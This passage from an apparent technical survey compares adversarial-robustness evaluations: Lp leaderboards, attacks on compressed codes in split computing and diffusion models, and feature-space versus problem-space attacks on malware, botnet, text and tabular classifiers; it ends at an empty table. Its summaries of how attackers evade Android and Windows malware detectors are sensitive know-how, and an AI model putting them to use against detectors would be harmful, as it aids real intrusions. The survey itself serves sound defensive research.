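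Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If an evaluator could run the long test on only 11 encoders, picking those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while picking those with the highest short-test survival would find five.

These were almost all ordinary networks under a small budget. Four adversarially trained encoders did no worse at 200 attack steps than at 10, because their margins were far too large for the attack to overcome. A short test may therefore be adequate for some defended networks, but it can seriously overstate the robustness of the undefended networks they are compared with.

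### No single best attack

Running an attack for more steps helps only if the attack suits the problem. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into components and recombined them. Four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers and two optional features gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware features.

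Each attack had a curve showing the victim's accuracy at each budget. An attack ranked higher the closer its curve stayed to the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. Some of the budgets also counted computing time.

The attack rankings carried over fairly well between threat models with the same Lp norm, but not between norms. They agreed least between L-infinity and L0, which counts how many input values change. Adversarial training could also change the rankings greatly, even under the same norm. On MNIST under L2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Testing a defended network with an attack chosen on an ordinary one could therefore make the defence look much better than it is.

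Sheatsley and colleagues' ranking of attacks shows that comparing defences across spaces requires a separately chosen attack for each space. Otherwise a defence may appear more robust in one space only because the attack is weaker there. PGD ranked only 49th among the 192 L-infinity attacks on MNIST by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1 per cent. It needed 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the best attack. The study did not rank defences, so it does not show that their order changes between norms.

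### The case for Lp leaderboards

An Lp leaderboard avoids some of these difficulties by fixing one space and one budget. Anyone can check whether an altered image lies within 8/255 of the original, and researchers can run new attacks on old models under the same rule. The results don't depend on how many wood-grain or JPEG attacks the organisers include. Years of work on Lp robustness have also produced strong attacks, while the attacks in ImageNet-UA have had much less scrutiny.

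Lp balls also suit *certification*, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget can change a network's answer. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench reports only the upper bounds that attacks provide because certified bounds often fall far below a network's actual robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification.

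RobustBench restricts which defences may enter so that its upper bounds on robust accuracy stay reliable. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time it sees the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. RobustBench also flags results that AutoAttack may have overestimated, and accepts lower robust accuracy figures from external attacks designed for a particular model.

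Each RobustBench leaderboard uses the threat model that the submitted networks trained on, which is the opposite of ImageNet-UA's rule. It therefore measures how well a defence resists the attacks it was built for and gives little information about other attacks. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary if an attacker can edit pixels freely, since a network that fails under tiny edits is then insecure whatever else it withstands. However, ConvNeXt-V2 does fairly well on UA2 with no L-infinity robustness, so such robustness is not necessary there.

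A fixed test can still contain mistakes, but shared code makes them easier to find and correct. RobustBench also ranks models on naturally occurring image corruptions, and according to its package notes, the code had been resizing and cropping those ImageNet pictures unnecessarily. Correcting this in May 2022 swapped the top two entries.

In 2026, RobustBench remains a standard source of models and results. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) loads its standard WideResNet models through it. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten CIFAR-10 entries from a March snapshot of the leaderboard, all evaluated at the original budget of 8/255. It reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points when it tests models under several norms, so a high rank under one norm is weak evidence of robustness even under other norms.

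The Lp problem is still far from solved. *VanillaBench* reports robust accuracies of 26 to 64 per cent for ImageNet models at 4/255, the same budget that RobustBench uses. A strong entry, a Swin-L network with the MeanSparse defence, classifies 78.80 per cent of clean images correctly and 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack. Models do better on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, where a MeanSparse WideResNet reaches 95.51 per cent on clean images and 87.28 per cent under attack.

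## Attacks on the compressed code sent from a device to a server

On RobustBench and ImageNet-UA, the network under attack always receives an ordinary image. In *split computing*, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network, compresses the resulting activations into a short code and sends it to a server, which runs the remaining layers. This reduces the device's computation and the data it transmits, but an attacker who can interfere with the transmission can change the code directly, without needing a decoder or a realistic image.

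*Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia, 2023) compares attacks on the compressed code with ordinary attacks on the image. The attacker eavesdrops on the wireless link and adds a perturbation to the code before it reaches the server. Some of the tests are white-box, and in the others the attacker sees only the class scores or the final answer.

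The usual reasons for a perturbation budget don't apply to the compressed code. Nobody looks at the code, so it needn't seem natural. The correct label depends on the photograph the device took, so changing the code can't change that label. A limit makes sense only as a stand-in for another constraint, such as the attacker's transmission power or a server check for unusual codes.

### Ten attacks in two spaces

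Zhang and colleagues ran ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. Four of the attacks, including PGD, use gradients; three use class scores; and three use only the predicted class. The main target was a ResNet-152 with a *bottleneck*, a narrow layer trained to produce a compressed code. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, every attack succeeded more often on the image than on the code, and the average success rate was 57.49% higher.

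Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether their percentages are relative differences or percentage points, but only percentage points make sense. They describe the same gap both as input attacks being 57.49% more successful and as code attacks being 57.49% less successful, but a relative rise of 57.49% would correspond to a relative fall of only 36.5%. The table therefore gives all the gaps in percentage points.

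| Budget | Network | Attacks | Input success minus code success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ResNet-152 with bottleneck | all ten | 57.49 |
| 0.01 | ResNet-152 with bottleneck | Triangle Attack | 88 |
| 0.003 | average of VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a bottleneck | PGD, N-Attack, Triangle Attack | 58.33 |
| 0.003 | VGG16 with bottleneck | PGD, N-Attack, Triangle Attack | 87.8 |
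| 0.05 | four networks with bottlenecks | Square Attack | 79.07 |
| 0.05 | four networks with bottlenecks | Triangle Attack | 87.22 |
| 0.05 | ResNet-50 without bottleneck, JPEG or rounded code | Square Attack | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | ResNet-50 without bottleneck, JPEG or rounded code | Triangle Attack | 0.25 |

In the last row, the device compressed its activations with JPEG or by rounding them, instead of using a trained bottleneck, and Triangle Attack worked equally well in both spaces. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from the trained bottleneck rather than from the attack targeting an inner layer.

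The choice of attacks also affects the gaps. Square Attack, which adds square blocks to an image, and Triangle Attack, which searches a small subspace, were among the least successful on codes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a compressed code has too few useful directions for such searches. But these attacks were developed for images, and Sheatsley and colleagues' results suggest that attacks should be chosen for each space, so a search designed for codes might narrow the gaps.

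### The information-theoretic argument

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that codes are harder to attack. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $X$ the image and $T$ the code. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the image reveals about the label, in bits. The device computes the code from the image alone, so the code can't reveal more about the label than the image does. This is the *data processing inequality*:

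$$I(X;Y)\ge I(T;Y)$$

They define distortion as the label information lost between the image and the code, $I(X;Y)-I(T;Y)$. Let $X_{adv}$ be an attacked image, $T'$ the code that the device computes from it, and $T_{adv}$ a code attacked directly. If both attacks cause the same distortion, then

$$I(X_{adv};Y)-I(T';Y)=I(X;Y)-I(T_{adv};Y)$$

An attacked image can't contain more information about the label than the original, so $I(X_{adv};Y)\le I(X;Y)$. It follows that the directly attacked code $T_{adv}$ keeps at least as much label information as $T'$, i.e. $I(T';Y)\le I(T_{adv};Y)$.

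Suppose the original image carries 3 bits about its label, the attacked image carries 2.5, and the distortion is 1 bit in both cases. The code computed from the attacked image then keeps 1.5 bits, while the directly attacked code keeps 2. The input attack removes 1.5 bits in total, but the definition of distortion leaves out the 0.5 bits lost when the attacker changes the image. If distortion meant the total loss from the original image, the two codes would keep equal amounts of information and the advantage would disappear.

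The inequality also requires the attacked image to depend on the label only through the original image. An attacker who uses the network's prediction meets this condition, but one who uses extra knowledge of the true label may not.

The server can answer incorrectly even when the codes retain label information. If an attack swapped the codes of two classes, the codes would still separate the classes perfectly, but the server would misclassify every input from both.

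### Equal numbers in unequal spaces

The experiments don't equalise this information distortion. They apply the same number $\epsilon$ to every entry of an image or code. For L-infinity attacks, this is the usual budget. For L2 attacks, it is the mean squared change, so the permitted length for $d$ entries is

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\epsilon d}$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so at $\epsilon=0.01$ an L2 attacker can move it by a distance of 38.8. The attacker could move a code with a hundredth as many entries by only 3.88. Giving both attacks the same average change or the same total length does not make them equally powerful, because the effect also depends on how strongly the server's layers respond to each entry.

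The same $\epsilon$ also allows much larger changes under L2 than under L-infinity. At 0.01, an L-infinity attacker can change a colour value by at most 2.55 levels out of 255, while an L2 attacker can make a root-mean-square change of 25.5 levels. At 0.05, the L2 figure rises to 57 levels, which would visibly degrade most photographs. Triangle Attack works under L2, so its very high success on images is partly due to the large changes it is allowed to make.

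A more basic problem is that the entries of a code have no fixed range, whereas colour values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the device multiplied every code by ten and the server divided it by ten. The system would give the same answer to every photograph, but adding a perturbation of 0.01 to the transmitted code would now have the effect that 0.001 had before. The system's measured robustness to code attacks would therefore rise.

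A budget relative to the signal avoids this problem. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), which studies images sent by radio, limits image attacks by an Lp norm and transmission attacks by the ratio of the attacker's power to the signal's. Multiplying both powers by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. But a power ratio and a pixel norm have no common unit. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) has the same difficulty. It attacks both the image and the transmitted code in a system for handwritten digits, and scales the code attack relative to the channel's noise. Using both attacks together did more harm than either alone, a result that doesn't require the two budgets to match.

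Kumari and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with inner layers weaker than the input. They set each layer's budget by how far pixel attacks displace that layer's activations. Their networks and training also differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, but the budget alone could explain much of the reversal. An attacker who can move the code about as far as an image attack does can often reproduce that attack's effect, and can also try codes that no permitted image would produce.

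### Code size and the position of the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues expect smaller codes to be more robust up to a point. They use a bound on how far the label information estimated from $n$ training examples can differ from its ideal value:

$$|I^*(Y;T)-I(Y;T)|\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal T||\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of values the code can take and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels. A smaller code lowers the bound, but a code that is too small discards information needed for correct answers.

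The bound can't predict the size of the effect. Even ten entries with 256 levels each allow about $10^{24}$ codes, far more than the square root of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which is about 1,130. The bound also concerns learning from a finite sample, not an attacker's search.

The experiment shows the expected pattern. An ordinary ResNet-152 had 78.31 per cent accuracy, while a version with a 12-channel bottleneck had 77.47 per cent and was harder to attack through its code. Reducing the bottleneck to three channels lowered accuracy to 70.01 per cent and made most attacks more successful, even though the L2 attacker could move the code only half as far at the same $\epsilon$.

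The position of the bottleneck also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis et al., 2024) compares networks with a shallow bottleneck near the input, a deep one just before the final layer, or none. The attacker changed the image, not the code, so the results show how a bottleneck filters an image attack. The table shows how many percentage points ResNet-50's accuracy fell. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error.

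| Dataset | Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | FGSM | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Carlini-Wagner | 34.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

Both bottlenecks improved robustness, the deep one more so. Making the whole network deeper helped only when combined with a bottleneck. On the small ImageNet pictures, the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 by 10.2, 5.4 and 3.0 points with a deep bottleneck, and by 38.0, 34.1 and 38.0 points without a bottleneck. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the reported drop of 88.9 points on CIFAR-10 exceeds the reported average clean accuracy of 85.25 per cent.

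Furutanpey and colleagues suggest that a longer path gives the network more opportunities to discard irrelevant detail, including the perturbation. But the deep and shallow bottlenecks also had different training objectives, and on the small ImageNet pictures the deep bottleneck's code was about 110 times smaller. A bottleneck just before the final layer makes the device run almost the entire network, which removes most of the reason for splitting it.

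A further test on MNIST attacked the encoder's output, pushing the code for each digit towards that of a "1". Accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 52.3 per cent for one with a deep bottleneck. The corresponding figures were 76.6 and 72.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and 33.2 and 34.7 per cent for ResNet-101, where the bottleneck version did slightly better. A bottleneck that resists attacks on the classifier can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks on its encoder.

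### Replacing the code without a budget

An attacker who controls the link can also replace the code entirely. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, consider an attacker who knows nothing about the network but has collected many of the activations it transmits. The attacker trains a VAE on them and uses it to encode an intercepted set of activations as $z_o$. The attacker then mixes this with another code, $z_t$:

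$$z_\nu=(1-\nu)z_o+\nu z_t$$

The VAE decodes the mixture into new activations for the server. The number $\nu$ sets the strength of the attack, and there is no Lp limit.

At an early split in AlexNet, the attack's success rate rose from 83.33 per cent at $\nu=0$ to 98.72 per cent at $\nu=0.6$. But at $\nu=0$ the attacker only encodes and decodes the activations, without mixing anything in, so most of the damage must come from the VAE's poor reconstruction. The corresponding figure for an early split in MobileNet was 97.12 per cent. Yousefi and Debroy report that later splits are easier to attack, which seems to conflict with the protection that Furutanpey and colleagues found in deep bottlenecks. However, each split has its own VAE, so differences between splits may reflect how well each VAE was trained. Yousefi and Debroy also attacked the data on the link instead of the input image.

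The server can check for such replacements, so a stealthy attack is one that evades this check, even though no person sees the data. A detector trained on normal activations was 96.9 per cent accurate on a clean connection and wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of genuine transmissions. When bursts of interference corrupted the connection, accuracy fell to 83.5 per cent and false alarms rose to 30.1 per cent. Yousefi and Debroy therefore added features that describe the normal pattern of noise. The size of the change an attacker can hide thus depends on the quality of the connection as well as on the network.

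### The encoder as the weak component

Experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest another reason direct code attacks can be weak. Anyone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune the model to generate new pictures of that person. To prevent this, the owner of the photographs can add faint adversarial changes before publishing them, so that a model fine-tuned on them produces distorted images. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns each photograph into a code, and its denoising network learns from the codes.

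Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, removed the encoder from this attack by running 100 steps of PGD directly on the codes, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. They then fine-tuned the model on the altered codes. These codes decoded to pictures with an unexpected change of style, and the fine-tuned model generated similar pictures, so it had learned what the codes showed instead of breaking down. Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD is much less effective when it can't exploit the encoder. Their evidence is a small set of example pictures, and a limit of 16/255 is again not equivalent for pixels and codes.

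Earlier experiments by Xue, Liang and colleagues (*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, 2023) partly answer the objection about scale. After normalising both spaces, they found that pixel attacks could change the code about ten times as much as the image. They then attacked the codes directly with a limit nearly ten times the pixel limit, and the denoising network still predicted the noise reasonably well. Xue and colleagues suggest that the denoiser may be hard to fool because it works with random noise at many different strengths, so a single change to the code has to work at all of them.

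They also encoded attacked photographs and decoded them without using the denoiser. The decoded images had the same blurring and strange patterns as the full model's edits of those photographs. Skipping the denoiser's derivatives in the attack roughly halved its memory use and doubled its speed without weakening the protection. Both results suggest that the encoder causes most of the damage.

An encoder can amplify changes to an image. If it stretches one direction of pixel space tenfold, a pixel change of 0.05 in that direction moves the code by 0.5. An attacker who changes the code directly, by at most 0.05, doesn't get this amplification. The first layers of a split network may amplify image attacks in the same way, which would help explain the gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured. But amplification can't fully explain the Stable Diffusion results, because the denoiser also withstood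 attacks with the larger code budget.

### Why decoded latent attacks still work

Shaar and colleagues also searched Stable Diffusion codes, as did Zheng, but their attacks fooled image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker uses an autoencoder separate from the classifier to decode the altered code into a picture. The classifier processes that picture from its first layer onwards, so the attacker can still exploit any weakness in its early layers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the altered code goes straight to the denoiser, and in split computing it goes straight to the server's layers.

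The perturbation limits also differ, because Shaar and colleagues limited the change to the decoded pixels rather than to the code. A small change to the code can cause a large change in the decoded image, which the classifier's layers may amplify further. Weak results from attacks on codes that are not decoded are therefore no evidence that attacks on decoded codes will fail.

Some communication systems combine the two situations, because the receiver decodes the transmitted code into an image. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) describes an attacker on the link who alters the code for an image of a cat so that it decodes as a tiger. A classifier that then outputs "tiger" has labelled the decoded image correctly but not the original. Whether this counts as a classifier error depends on which image supplies the correct label.

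## Feature vectors against real objects in malware, network traffic, text and tables

Attackers who want to evade a malware or fraud detector can rarely set its input numbers directly, unlike an attacker who controls the link between a device and a server and can write any numbers into the transmitted code. The detector computes its input numbers, called *features*, from a program, a network connection or a customer's record, and the attacker can only change that original object. Many evaluations still change the features directly because this is much faster and works with standard attacks such as PGD.

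### Why a feature vector may have no matching object

DREBIN, an Android malware detector, records with a 1 or 0 whether an app contains each of more than a million permissions, web addresses, program calls and other components. Changing a 1 to a 0 may require removing a permission that the malware needs. Changing a 0 to a 1 requires adding code, which may add other features too.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the difficulty of turning a feature vector back into an app the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. The mapping from apps to vectors has no inverse, so an attacker can't compute an app from the vector they want. The mapping also isn't differentiable, so PGD can't follow the loss gradient back to the app's code.

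Changing the features of network traffic can also produce a record that no real traffic could match. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) gives the example of a record that lists the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections of 50 bytes each make 500 bytes, so a record that lists a total of 600 is impossible. In text, a small change to the vector that represents a word usually produces a vector that matches no word.

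### Three kinds of attack and four conditions

An *unconstrained feature attack* can change any entry of the feature vector within a total distance budget. A *constrained feature attack* must also satisfy rules, such as fixed entries, permitted ranges and equations between features, so its examples are only as realistic as those rules. A *problem-space attack* changes the object itself, recomputes the features and runs the model on them.

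Write $z$ for the object, $\varphi$ for the feature mapping and $T$ for a sequence of changes. A problem-space attack looks for a $T$ that makes the model misclassify $\varphi(T(z))$. Pierazzi and colleagues require the changed object to meet four conditions:

1. **Available transformations:** the attacker can actually carry out the changes, for example by adding code to an app.
2. **Preserved semantics:** the object still does what it did before. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on a set of tests.
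3. **Plausibility:** the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions usually alters more features than the attacker intended. Suppose $x$ is the original vector and $\delta$ the desired change. The real object then has the features

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

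where $\eta$ holds the *side-effect features*. A new program call, for instance, needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and these may switch on entries of their own. The side effects can help the evasion or spoil it, and the attacker usually can't predict which.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some feature change that satisfies the domain's constraints fools the model. A model that withstood every such change would therefore also withstand attacks that use real objects. But a test with a small distance budget doesn't cover every such change. For example, their attack transplants working code from harmless apps into malware, and one transplanted piece can change many features at once.

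### Android detectors ranked under both kinds of attack

A 2025 competition tested Android malware detectors in both feature space and problem space. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results in *DeepTrust*. They include results for their own detector, also called DeepTrust, which they evaluated on the problem-space test but did not enter in that test. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught. Each attack could change at most 100 features.

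| Detector | No attack | Feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

C-PCT rises from fourth place to second, ahead of SecSVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights over more features. The order of the other four doesn't change, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.7.

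The change of space may not be the only cause of C-PCT's gain. Both attacks used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful changes, and both could see the detector's score. But only the feature-space attacker knew which features the detector used, and the problem-space attacker's ignorance of them may explain some of the gain. The problem-space attacker was also limited to edits that left the app working, such as adding a permission or disguising a component's name.

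### Training on cheap attacks and testing on realistic ones

Realistic attacks are slow, which matters most for adversarial training because it needs thousands of examples. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues asked whether a developer could train on cheap, unrealistic attacks and still be protected against realistic ones. They tested this on three uses with seven datasets:

- **Text:** DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. The cheap attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms.
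- **Botnet traffic:** a neural network looked for the traffic of three families of hijacked computers, called Neris, Rbot and Virut. The cheap attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, is a constrained feature attack that adjusts related features together so that the record stays possible.
- **Windows malware:** a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified program files. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the file itself and runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The cheap attacks were PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic search that Dyrmishi and colleagues ran both with and without rules on the features.

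The realistic attacks were between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than the fastest attack for the same use. For text, PWWS took 0.57 seconds per example and DeepWordBug took 0.15. For malware, AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example and PGD on feature vectors took 0.002. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD.

The examples that took little compute to generate were unrealistic. A proofreading tool caught 87.4 per cent of DeepWordBug's successful sentences, compared with 7.3 per cent of TextFooler's. None of the PGD examples for botnets or malware satisfied the known rules on features. All the MoEvA2 examples generated with those rules satisfied them, but this did not guarantee that a working program with those features existed.

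The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack after each kind of training. For text, the realistic training always used TextFooler. For malware, the lower-compute training used PGD.

| Data | Tested against | Normal training | Cheap attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
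| | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on examples that take little compute to generate protected the botnet detectors completely, helped a little with text and did almost nothing for malware. On malware, training on MoEvA2 examples worked no better than training on PGD examples, leaving 75.8 per cent accuracy with the rules enforced and 75.4 per cent without them.

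The text results against TextFooler understate the benefit of training on misspellings, which takes little compute, because the competing model had trained on TextFooler itself. Neither model had trained on PWWS. Against that attack, training on misspellings achieved between 36 and 56 per cent of the gain from training on TextFooler, compared with between 12 and 31 per cent against TextFooler. Even this comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler, since PWWS also replaces words with synonyms.

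The perfect botnet scores need some caution. On Rbot, the normally trained detector had an AUC of only 63.5 on ordinary traffic, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so it was already a poor detector. The robustness test also used only botnet traffic, so a detector that had become more likely to flag any traffic, botnet or not, could score 100 per cent on it. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two classes across all thresholds, so it would not reveal the extra false alarms.

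Training on more of the examples that take little compute to generate didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of these examples, training for 20 epochs instead of 5 on text and using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 on malware. Robust accuracy on text fluctuated but never reached the level of TextFooler training, and on malware it stayed flat. They did not run this test on botnets, where training on these examples had already brought robust accuracy to 100 per cent.

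### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by comparing where the two kinds of attack move the same input. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Aggressiveness* measures how far an attack moves an input $x$ to reach the adversarial example $\hat x$:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

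Here $D$ is Euclidean distance and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. Suppose the nearest harmless program is at a distance of 5 from a piece of malware. An attack that moves the malware by 0.1 has an aggressiveness of 0.02, which was PGD's average. To match AIMED's average of 42.26, an attack would have to move it by about 211.

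For malware, the table compares AIMED with PGD. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy from training on low-compute attacks divided by the gain from training on realistic attacks. For text, robust accuracy is measured against TextFooler.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
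| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Malware stands out on both measures. A cosine of 0.39 means the two changes are about 67 degrees apart, and AIMED moves the features about 2,000 times as far as PGD. Training on tiny changes in one direction plausibly gives no protection against much larger changes in another.

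However, direction and aggressiveness can't explain why adversarial training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detectors completely but gave only partial protection on text. The text attacks matched each other closely on both measures. On Neris and Virut, FENCE was about four times as aggressive as PGD, although Dyrmishi and colleagues describe their aggressiveness as similar.

They explain each result separately. For botnets, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For text, TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug left some areas uncovered. But they measured spread as a sum of distances, which also grows with the number of successful examples. For inoffensive tweets, TextFooler's total was only 6 per cent higher.

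A simpler explanation for the botnet result is that PGD's search region contained FENCE's. In training, both attacks had an L2 budget of 12 in the same feature space, and FENCE had extra constraints. A model that resists every change within the budget must also resist the realistic ones within it. This explanation doesn't apply to AIMED, which changed the features much more than PGD's budget allowed.

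Three use cases are too few to establish the diagnosis, especially as only malware differs clearly in direction and aggressiveness. The training methods also differed, since the botnet model trained on fresh attacks throughout and the malware model trained once on a fixed set of examples. The random forest has no usable gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues made the PGD examples on a separate neural network, and many of them may never have fooled the forest. The malware averages are also doubtful. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose mean is only 0.02, so the two figures look swapped. If they are, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average. A stronger test would vary the direction and length of the training attacks separately on one model.

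Other results support training on altered feature vectors in some settings, which takes less computation than training on altered real objects. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) found that training on unconstrained examples was enough to defend neural networks for tabular data against constrained attacks. DeepTrust also trained on changes to feature vectors, and the problem-space attack barely reduced its detection rate. But DeepTrust combines several networks and an anomaly detector, so adversarial training may not be the only reason for this result.

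### Realistic attacks also differ from one another

Training on one realistic attack doesn't guarantee protection against others. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two problem-space attacks on seven Android malware detectors. Both add pieces of code from the same collection, taken from harmless apps. APG, by Pierazzi and colleagues, chooses pieces greedily for each app, while the REPLICANT attack learns a general strategy by reinforcement learning.

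After 15 rounds of training on APG, the detectors still missed 35.6 per cent of APG's malware and 62.4 per cent of REPLICANT's. After training on REPLICANT, they missed 16.3 per cent of APG's and 9.9 per cent of REPLICANT's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because APG reuses a small set of code pieces while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns.

The ranking of the detectors depended heavily on the attack used to test them. Among the detectors trained on APG, the random forest was the most robust against APG, which evaded it 7.8 per cent of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 77.4 per cent of the time. The rankings of the seven detectors under the two attacks had a correlation of only 0.21, although both attacks used the same perturbation space and the same code pieces.

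Protection also weakened when the attacker gained new material. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on REPLICANT attacks that used half of the code pieces. When they gave the attacker the rest, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7 to 91.3 per cent. The set of available transformations therefore works like a budget, and a robustness score measured with one set is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with a larger one.

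### A latent attack on tables

Tables mix numbers with categories, which makes distance hard to define. Models often represent a category with three options as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) or (0,0,1). Switching options then always changes the vector by an L2 distance of about 1.41, whether the two options are nearly the same or completely different. A number can change by any amount.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching the latent space of a VAE, much as Stutz and colleagues did for images. The encoder turns each category into a short list of learned numbers, combines these with the numerical columns and produces a code of 8 or 16 entries. The decoder returns a value for each numerical column and a probability for each category, and the attack picks the most probable category. During training, a small classifier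 that takes the code as input helps separate the classes.

To attack a row with label $y$, they encode it as $z$ and look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\max\Big(f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\neq y}f_i(\tilde x),\,0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad \tilde x=\mathrm{dec}(z+\delta)$$

where $f_i$ is the target model's score for class $i$ and $\lambda=1$. The first term falls to zero once a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. The second keeps the latent change small, but there is no fixed budget. The search runs for up to 300 steps.

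Their main measure, the *in-distribution success rate* (IDSR), discounts attacks that produce unusual rows:

$$\mathrm{IDSR}=\mathrm{ASR}\times(1-O_r)$$

ASR is the attack success rate and $O_r$ is the share of attacked rows that are outliers. A row is an outlier if its code lies too far from the average training code, allowing for how much the codes vary in each direction. With a success rate of 80 per cent and an outlier rate of 20 per cent, the IDSR is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The share of rows that both fool the model and look normal can differ from this product. In this example, it could range from 60 per cent, if every outlier were a success, to 80 per cent, if every outlier were a failure.

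### Results on six datasets

He and colleagues attacked three types of model: an ordinary neural network, a soft decision tree (a tree whose branches make graded choices) and TabTransformer. Besides PGD on the features, they tested two earlier latent attacks that use the same VAE. One runs PGD on the codes, and the other, DeltaZ, multiplies the entries of the code and works only with two classes. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the IDSR, averaged over the three models.

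| Dataset | PGD on features | PGD on codes | DeltaZ | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
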